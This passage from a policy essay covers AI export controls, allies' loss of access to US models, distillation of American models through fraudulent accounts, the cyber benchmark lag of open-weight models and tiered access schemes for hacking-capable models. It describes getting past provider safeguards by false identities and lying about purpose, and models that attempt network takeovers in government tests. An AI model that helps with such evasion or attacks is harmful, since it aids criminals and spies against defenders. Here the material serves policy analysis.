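Legislation has been slower. Shortly before the order, the European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, cloud services, AI and open-source software. EU laws usually take more than a year to pass, and the package does not appear to have become law by December 2026. The cut-off strengthened political support for such plans, but it appears to have started few, if any, large programmes.

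A British model may be the first new product to appear. A group of companies is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. RUSI reports that a coalition including BAE Systems and Thales UK will help design a "fully sovereign" British model, which appears to be the same one. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, a promotional article from Telefónica Tech dated October, described a British sovereign model as still under development. Telefónica Tech, which is helping to shape the model, belongs to a Spanish group, and Thales UK belongs to a French one.

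Allies' access to American models remained uncertain. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that OpenAI confined the first release of its next model to the United States. In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, says that the main request of Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but that he came home without even an informal promise.

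Britain had a similar surprise in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

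The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute tests models for safety and belongs to one of America's closest allies. If its access can change twice in a few weeks, a Portuguese water company can hardly rely on keeping its own access.

### Whether the order was aimed at allies

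Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, criticises the order but rejects the claim that Washington targeted Europe with a kill switch. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they turned to export controls, which by their nature apply to foreigners.

He reviews the other legal options and finds none that could have worked as quickly. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, so it would be an awkward way to stop a company from releasing a product. The United States also has no agency that can recall AI software as it can recall a drug. In his account, Europeans lost access because US law had no direct way to stop Americans from using the models too.

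Reiners also thinks the fears were overblown. He argues that the White House could coerce allies without ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop selling.

This is persuasive about 12 June but explains less of what came later. Approved American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, while allied hospitals and utilities stayed cut off. In September, an official told Politico that reviewing models before partners saw them had "been our policy with every new frontier model". These events show that American users came first, though they don't show hostility towards Europe. A French utility that has lost access to its model faces the same risk whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

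Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, but he disagrees with politicians who said Europe was better off without the models. He argues that banks and hospitals need such tools to find flaws before attackers do.

### How far independence is affordable

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state apart from the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models. The cost of a leading training run has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, if a run costs $1 billion in 2027, one in 2030 would cost nearly $14 billion. Growth may slow, and existing abilities quickly get cheaper to reproduce, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined country can therefore match last year's leading models, but it would find it harder to keep up with the leaders.

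Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of electricity, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Rich governments also remain dependent on foreign providers despite heavy spending. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet its chips are American and it accepted limits on cooperation with China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American.

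Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. In their model, a government chooses a level of openness to foreign technology, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1. The benefits of openness, g ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as O rises, while the risk, pO, grows steadily. The government gives the benefits a weight of 1 − α and the risk a weight of λ. It should open up until a little more openness adds as much risk as benefit:

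(1 − α)gk ÷ (1 + kO) = λp, so O = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1 ÷ k.

With the invented values (1 − α)g = 0.5, k = 9 and λp = 0.8, the best level of openness is about 0.51. If a shock such as the June cut-off doubles the perceived risk, the best level falls to about 0.20. The risk would have to rise more than fivefold from its initial level before isolation became the best choice.

In the model, spending on domestic computing makes a country more sovereign but does not reduce the risk of using foreign services. This leaves out the main benefit of a good domestic backup, which is that the country suffers less if foreign services are cut off and so can risk using more foreign AI.

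### Woodward and Rogoyski's layers

Woodward and Rogoyski build their strategy around such backups. They recommend several layers of protection, most of which a country could buy for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Access guarantees protect an ally from suddenly losing the best models. They cost little, but the United States may want concessions in return, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the Emirates accepted. The ally also still depends on the United States to honor them.

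A country can also run trained models in data centres that it controls, which Woodward and Rogoyski call inference sovereignty. This protects government departments and utilities if a foreign cloud company stops serving them, and it keeps their queries under national control. The two authors estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country would still depend on imported chips. A US export ban would not stop installed chips from working, but the country could not easily replace or add to them.

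Those data centres need models that nobody can withdraw, so the strategy relies on open-weight models. Adapting one to a national language or a particular job costs less than $10 million. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosting service can close as easily as a model API. Governments also need enough hardware to run the model. For Kimi K3, the developer recommends at least 64 linked AI chips.

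Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government could stop the release of later versions. In July 2026, the US government was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A stored copy would still work after either decision, but it would gradually fall behind newer models without updates.

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a model "fully open and sovereign" only if outsiders can rebuild it from public data and code. This excludes models adapted from open weights whose training data is secret. The standard is useful to a ministry that fears hidden flaws or biases, but having the weights is enough to keep using a model if a foreign provider cuts off access.

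Small countries can pool their money in shared computing centres, as European states already do with supercomputers. This gives them capacity and bargaining power that none would have alone. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so four or five would cost $12 billion to $25 billion. They would run on imported chips and on industrial electricity at roughly twice the American price. Member states would also depend on each other, and would need to agree beforehand whose work comes first in an emergency.

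Skilled staff help a government judge a supplier's claims and switch to a backup when the main service fails. Independent testing and a supply of trained staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and those staff can still leave for better-paid jobs in California.

The last layer is ordinary cyber security, such as patching software, protecting passwords and watching networks for intruders. Most successful attacks, whether or not they use AI, still exploit basic failings. Woodward and Rogoyski give no total cost, but they think that for a country with limited resources, a pound spent on these measures almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. American companies will still supply much of the software and its patches.

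In the earlier power grid example, the engineers would combine these layers. They would normally use the American model, but would also keep an open-weight model on servers in their own country and regularly practise switching to it. If they lost access to the American model, they would still have a weaker one to use.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest using two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. In practice the second country would be China, and few NATO members would let a live Chinese service examine their power grid. A Chinese model running on the grid operator's own servers would be easier to accept, though engineers would still need to test it carefully.

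### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is an earlier case of allies relying on a service that one country controls. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, but the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began its first services in December 2016. The EU set aside about €7 billion for Galileo and a smaller navigation system for 2014 to 2020, and another €9 billion for 2021 to 2027. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

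In 2007, the United States announced that it would buy new GPS satellites without the feature that degraded the civilian signal. Leaving the feature out of the hardware was a stronger commitment than a verbal promise, but Europe continued with Galileo. Fear of being cut off was only part of Europe's motive, because it also wanted the industrial benefits and a system under civilian control.

The comparison between Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, and AI fails. A navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, while a leading AI model can fall behind within months. Galileo also improved navigation for everyone, because a phone can combine its signals with those of GPS. A weaker European model would add little as long as a better American one still worked.

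GPS is also less intrusive than an AI service. An AI provider can read a hospital's questions and close its account. The United States can jam GPS in an area, but it cannot use GPS to monitor or cut off individual users, because the satellites broadcast to everyone and receive nothing back from users' phones.

Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe than promises about GPS, because private companies also owe duties to their shareholders and creditors. But those companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to oppose cutting off foreign customers. Anthropic publicly objected to such a cut-off in June 2026, but its foreign customers still lost access to its two most capable models for more than two weeks.

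### What a credible guarantee would contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. With published criteria, allies would have known in June whether a single way around a model's safeguards was enough to trigger a worldwide withdrawal. Two days' notice would have given companies time to move their work to another model.

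No government will promise to wait two days if it believes an attack is under way. A guarantee could therefore allow an immediate suspension that would end after, say, 72 hours unless the United States had shown its allies the evidence and consulted them.

Exemptions need technical preparation, since Anthropic had no quick way in June to tell its users apart. Allied governments could register their hospitals, utilities and cyber agencies in advance, and providers could give them separate accounts that would stay open when others closed. A hacker could still steal an exempt organisation's login, so its staff would have to pass strong identity checks.

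The hardest part of a guarantee for AI is providing a remedy if it is broken. A treaty or an act of Congress is more difficult to undo than a letter from one official, which another can withdraw. The Pentagon already has arrangements with allied defence ministries that let each side ask for priority from the other's suppliers, but they are not legally binding. A guarantee for AI could require compensation, so that breaking it would at least cost money.

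Allies have chokepoints of their own, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections to Pax Silica only after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy US export controls on such equipment. Europe could have demanded access to models in return. Withholding the machines would be a poor remedy because it would reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs.

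A guarantee of supply is easiest to believe when the ally already holds what it needs. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must keep stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so they do not depend only on exporters' promises. In 2025, Microsoft made a similar commitment for software, saying it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary.

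An AI developer could store a sealed copy of its model in an allied data centre and give the host government the right to run it if normal service stopped. The copy would be a tempting target for spies, and the US government would have good reason to object if the model was dangerous enough to restrict. An older model would be more realistic, since its theft would do less harm and it could still handle much of a power grid's routine security work.

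## Does refusal keep the capability from those refused?

A power company that suddenly loses its AI model is disrupted at once, because it obeys the law and has planned its work around the service. The hackers and foreign laboratories that officials want to stop may lose much less, because they can try another seller, use a false identity, or wait for someone to publish a similar model.

### Denied, delayed or dearer

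Refusal denies a capability if the refused customer never gets it, or gets it only after it has stopped mattering. It delays the capability if the customer gets it months or years later than it otherwise would have. Sometimes refusal only means that the customer has to spend more money or effort, or take more legal risk, to get the capability on time.

These outcomes would look different in test results. Testers could give the same hacking test every few months to the best American model and to the best model a refused group can get. If refusal denied the capability, the group's score would stay near zero while the American score rose. If refusal only delayed it, the group's score would follow a similar curve some months behind. If the scores matched, refusal could at most have made access more expensive, and the evidence would be in rents, black-market prices and the number of accounts the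 group had to replace.

A lag in the scores can have causes other than refusal. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own models may be behind because it has less money or experience, and might still be behind if every American company sold to it. The lag is a fair measure of what refusal took from a hacker who only wants to use a model, because he could have had the best one immediately if nobody had refused him.

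### How falling costs wear down a control

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, examines how long such controls can last. In its framework, actors acquire a capability once it is worth more to them than it costs. After someone demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A control can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

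Take a hacking ability that costs $90 million to reproduce today, and assume that the cost falls threefold every year. A criminal gang that values the ability at $10 million would acquire it in two years. If a control quadruples the cost, the gang has to wait until falling costs have cancelled the increase:

delay = log 4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months.

The gang gets the ability after about three and a quarter years instead of two. A foreign intelligence agency that values the ability at $500 million would pay the higher price of $360 million immediately, so the control only raises the agency's cost. The control would keep the ability from the gang permanently only if the cost stopped falling while still above $10 million.

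Strengthening the control adds less delay than one might expect. An eightfold increase in cost delays those refused only seven or eight months longer than a fourfold increase, and a five-year delay would require a 243-fold increase. The threefold annual fall in cost used here is invented but plausible. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year before counting cheaper chips.

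Enforcement also gets harder as the capability gets cheaper, because more actors find it worth the price. If ten groups would pay $90 million, and each year the price falls to a third and the number of groups willing to pay it triples, there will be 810 such groups after four years. An agency that investigated each one separately would need 81 times its original budget. Sytsma therefore favours enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Identity checks at a few large cloud companies might qualify, since one company can check many customers.

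Sytsma argues that containment fails only if several conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence most of them. But he expects export controls and cloud rules to delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it permanently, and he advises governments to use the delay to address whatever else is needed to turn the capability into harm. Someone who learns from a model how to make a poison still needs the ingredients, which a government can control. An attack on software needs few scarce materials, so in that case the time is probably best used to fix the software.

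### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but for years they did little to stop Chinese companies from using the same chips elsewhere. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

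The Wall Street Journal traced how INF Tech's chips reached Indonesia. According to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation, the American server maker Aivres bought them from Nvidia and sold them in 32 server racks to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company the US government had blacklisted in 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent company.

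Tencent's deal is far larger than INF Tech's. A Blackwell chip does roughly twice the work of an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 would match the 30,000 H100s in the earlier training example. Tencent's chips could complete 10^26 operations in about three months, while INF Tech's would need about 21 months. Tan says INF Tech had enough chips to refine a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

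Tan describes such arrangements as legal under the law in force in May 2026. The chips had gone to buyers in Indonesia and Japan, not China, and INF Tech was not on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not then treat rental as an export. It could have required chip exporters to forbid rental as a condition of their licences, but according to Tan it had not used this power.

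In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that advanced chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence, but it did not tell legitimate data-centre operators to stop their existing work. The legality of the older deals has been disputed since November, when the bureau reinterpreted its 2023 rule.

The export controls did not keep these companies from using the chips. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. It is harder to tell whether the companies paid more by using chips abroad. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip, but that presumably includes electricity, buildings and staff for several years, and nobody can compare it with an American customer's price without knowing the contract's length.

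The November 2026 rule restricts rentals of computing power worldwide and requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if they file monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the rental threshold can count capacity across linked data centres, so splitting a job among connected buildings would not avoid it.

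Chinese companies had time to prepare. Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules. Smaller laboratories considered doing the same, and grey-market traders began stockpiling restricted chips. A reserved data centre will still need a licence, but the bureau cannot control chips already stored in China.

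Tan had argued in May that the United States should restrict rentals at home and abroad together, because restricting only those abroad would push Chinese customers towards American data centres. The rule restricts only rentals abroad. The shift may be small, though. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. A Chinese laboratory that moved its training to an American data centre would still have its computing power, though the US government might learn some of its secrets.

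It is too early to measure the rule's effect. If the rule works, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones during 2027, although a shortage of money or of good Chinese-made chips could also widen the gap.

### Copying a model through its answers

A ban on selling access to a model is harder to enforce than a ban on selling chips, because the customer needs only an account. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, yet it reports that three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites this count and describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also describes several kinds of reseller that connect Chinese developers to American models, some of them ordinary businesses that offer programmers many models through one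 service.

The American companies said the purpose was distillation. This undermines a refusal for longer than ordinary use of a false account, because the developer keeps the answers, and whatever ability its model has gained from them, after the provider closes the account. If the developer then publishes the model, everyone else the provider refused can have that ability too.

CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Shared equally, that would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to refine its R1 model. Each company's share would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, a very large supply of training material. CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", though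 it is closer to one order of magnitude on these figures.

Bans seem to have made this access harder but not ended it. CNAS says the operators replaced closed accounts immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so refusal delayed access by at most a day in that case.

The measurements come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse. Outsiders cannot check the attribution. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign but did not name those responsible. These three companies can count only what they detect, so the true volume may be higher.

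It is even less certain how much the copying helped. To find out, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. It argues instead that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not invest so much in something useless. This reasonable argument shows only that the companies expected a benefit. Epoch AI found some direct evidence in small tests on publicly available models, where distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks.

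### How far open-weight models lag

A hacker whom every American company has refused can still download an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates how much worse such models are at hacking than the best closed ones. The institute tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from exercises for non-experts to work for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

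AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The older capability was also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An attacker who needs only last winter's capabilities may therefore save money by switching away from American providers.

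Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before those advances, so AISI's estimate of its lag does not show how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or later models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided an early test of this question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, compared it with leading American models shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. The ExploitBench test requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome of such an attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

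| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In the row on code execution, neither Chinese model succeeded even once, which looks like denial, but the result is from a single month. A later model could succeed, and the apparent denial would then have been only a delay.

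Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

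The table also overstates the American models' practical advantage for an attacker. They ran without their usual safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses him.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 and based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the model's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the American models had refused to answer questions about attacks, leaving nothing to copy, but nobody has shown that this happened.

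Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports. In October it announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing hacking material from the training data. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the new model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the cuts. The new model still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores, and the test is different from the one in the table.

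The best closed models had also improved. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

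AISI had again removed the safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. But CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that nobody had expected a model to pass before 2027.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months still held, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because the jump may be harder to reproduce and because Moonshot says it does not want its published models to extend the frontier of hacking ability. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which should give a better estimate.

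### What a few months are worth to defenders

Critics of controls often argue that it is pointless to withhold something everyone will soon have. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that dangerous abilities will spread, noting that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. But she calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

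The buffer's value depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs. Say a browser company uses a closed model to find a flaw in April and releases a fix in May. Most users will have installed it automatically by September, when an open-weight model able to find the same flaw appears, so the delay will have protected them. A waterworks with a similar flaw in its pump controllers may have to wait for its annual shutdown to fix it, and attackers could exploit the flaw before then.

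Many organisations may resemble the waterworks. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. An organisation that has ignored unpatched systems and default passwords for years may not fix them in five more months.

If open-weight models always trail frontier models by five months, defenders get five months' warning of every new ability. This is a considerable advantage for software companies that can test and update their products continuously, and their customers benefit without doing much themselves.

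However, this lead gives defenders only a warning unless they have access to the better models while it lasts. The US order of June 2026 cut off many allied defenders for at least 18 days of a lead that may last only four months.

Attackers who can get access to a closed model do not have to wait for an open one. The group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign used Claude by lying about its purpose. How long refusal delays attackers therefore depends on their quickest route to a capable model. A skilled group with a false account may face almost no delay, although the provider can still filter its requests and eventually shut it out. A less skilled criminal who cannot keep an account may have to wait for an open model.

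### One provider alone, or all of them

When one company refuses a customer, the customer loses only the difference between that company's model and the best one it can still get. In April 2026, that difference was probably small for anyone who could turn to OpenAI. Mythos Preview was exceptional, but AISI saw GPT-5.5 make a comparable advance in the same month. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from people who would misuse it, but how much time this gave defenders depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

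A refusal by one seller achieves more when that seller has no close rival. Nvidia has come closest to that position. Its policy of refusing data centres that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies could deny a small operator the best hardware. But NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023 to 2025. As other chips improve, a data centre that Nvidia turns away will have more choices, unless the law also stops other suppliers from selling to it.

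If all the American developers and cloud companies refused the same customer, its best legal substitute would usually be an open-weight model. By AISI's figures, that would set the customer back four to seven months, and perhaps longer for abilities that appeared after April. Joint refusal can therefore lengthen the delay from days or weeks to several months. This is probably the most that American providers can achieve against a customer willing to use other people's models.

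Developers would also have to work together to detect the customer. A developer cannot see all the requests to its model when several cloud companies also sell it. CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts and the model's responses with its developer. The law and privacy duties also limit what developers can tell one another about suspicious accounts. If OpenAI and Anthropic refuse the same company but cannot compare their evidence, a false identity that one has exposed may still work at the other.

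A foreign laboratory that trains its own models needs chips more than it needs an account with a model supplier. Joint action has more promise with chips, because a few companies supply the best ones and rivals need years to replace them. The November rule binds all exporters of the chips it covers, so a data centre refused Nvidia's chips cannot simply order from another American designer. Chinese-made chips remain an alternative, though Tan reports that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of them for export.

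Even a complete American agreement would not cover open-weight models from China. Chinese developers or their government would also have to restrict what is released. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro are a small step of this kind. In October, China also proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced its model. The controls' effect on the lag would depend largely on whether officials treated publishing a model's weights as an export.

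## Can prices and access tiers do better than refusal?

Closed models lead open ones by a few months. Access tiers and differential pricing are ways to give defenders alone the benefit of that lead, which a provider wastes if it refuses everyone and shares with attackers if it sells to everyone.

### Why one high price selects the wrong customers

Suppose a year's access to a model that is good at hacking is worth 100 to a defender, such as a small water company, and 500 to an attacker, such as a ransomware gang. At a price of 50, both buy. At 200, only the gang buys. At 600, neither does. No single price can exclude the attacker without also excluding the defender, because the attacker is willing to pay more.

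These numbers are invented, but the order is plausible for poor defenders. A gang keeps its ransom, while most of the benefit of a secure water supply goes to residents who aren't billed for the model. A high price could work where the defender can outbid the attacker, as a large bank might outbid a petty criminal. But some attackers pay nothing, such as criminals who use a stolen API key and leave its owner with the charges.

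Now let the provider charge verified customers 20 and everyone else 600. An attacker who cannot get verified will not pay 600 for something worth 500 to him. If he can pass verification at a cost of c, by forging papers or setting up a front company, his total cost is 20 + c. He is deterred only if

20 + c > 500, so c > 480.

The higher price is not part of this condition, so raising it from 600 to 6,000 would make no difference to an attacker who can pass the check. The scheme therefore depends more on verification than on price.

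Honest customers also have to spend time and money on verification. The water company will buy only if verification costs it less than 80, since access is worth 100 to it and costs 20. The check therefore has to be cheap for defenders and at least six times as expensive for attackers. An honest customer who cannot pass it, such as a self-taught researcher without an employer, would have to pay 600 for access worth 100 to her, which in practice amounts to a refusal.

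Monitoring lowers the verification cost needed to deter an attacker. If the provider usually closes his account after he has gained 100 of his 500, each false identity is worth only 100 to him, and a verification cost above 80 is enough. Discounts raise the required cost slightly, because attackers who pass the check get them too.

### The differential-access framework

In 2025, researchers proposed a detailed scheme for AI hacking tools called "differential access". They wanted developers to actively help defenders as well as keep attackers out. A developer would first rate its model's hacking skill on a scale from none to that of a well-resourced state, using the model's highest score in any area.

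The developer would promote access to a weak model, for instance by publishing it or subsidising its use. It would manage access to a stronger model by giving approved defenders more access than the public. If a model could give a small gang the powers of a state, the developer would deny access by default and admit only a few organisations.

The researchers would choose defenders by how many people rely on an organisation and whether it can use the model safely. Apple and Microsoft do well on both counts, so they would get access early. Many people rely on a water company, but it may have nobody who can run the tools, and a thief might easily steal its login. The researchers would often give access to the security firms that protect such companies instead. They would also admit independent security researchers, who find many flaws in open-source software. These independent researchers are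 numerous and hard to supervise, so they would be among the first to lose access if a new model proved much more dangerous.

Applicants would explain what they wanted the model for. The developer, or an outside body, would check their legal status and security practices, and sometimes the backgrounds of their staff. Approved users could then get working attack code, which filters block for ordinary users. Access could expire unless the customer renewed it, or end once a particular job was finished. If a model was too dangerous to share, its operator could use it to run test attacks on defenders' systems and give them only the findings.

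Price plays a small part in the framework. The researchers suggest grants, discounts and tax incentives for defenders, but no prices meant to deter anyone else. People without approval would get the filtered model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

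Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. That would be a negligible expense for JPMorganChase, but it might be a significant one for volunteers who maintain a free program.

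In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's waterworks would affect far fewer, although an attack on the company that writes its software might approach that number.

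Smaller defenders got more limited access in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the newer Mythos 5 in the background and return only results such as a list of flaws or a suggested patch. The user cannot ask the model to write an attack. Business customers pay the standard rate for these scans. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software.

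In October, Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing members to the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Test attacks on systems such as power grids |
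| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for more dangerous kinds of access. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A criminal gang would find it slow and expensive to build a front company that met these conditions, but a foreign intelligence agency could probably do it. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

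Some honest customers also fail to qualify. An independent researcher who writes attack code to prove that a flaw is real cannot apply for Red Team Access, regardless of her reputation or budget. Members must generally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, but some security firms may have promised their clients not to allow this. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

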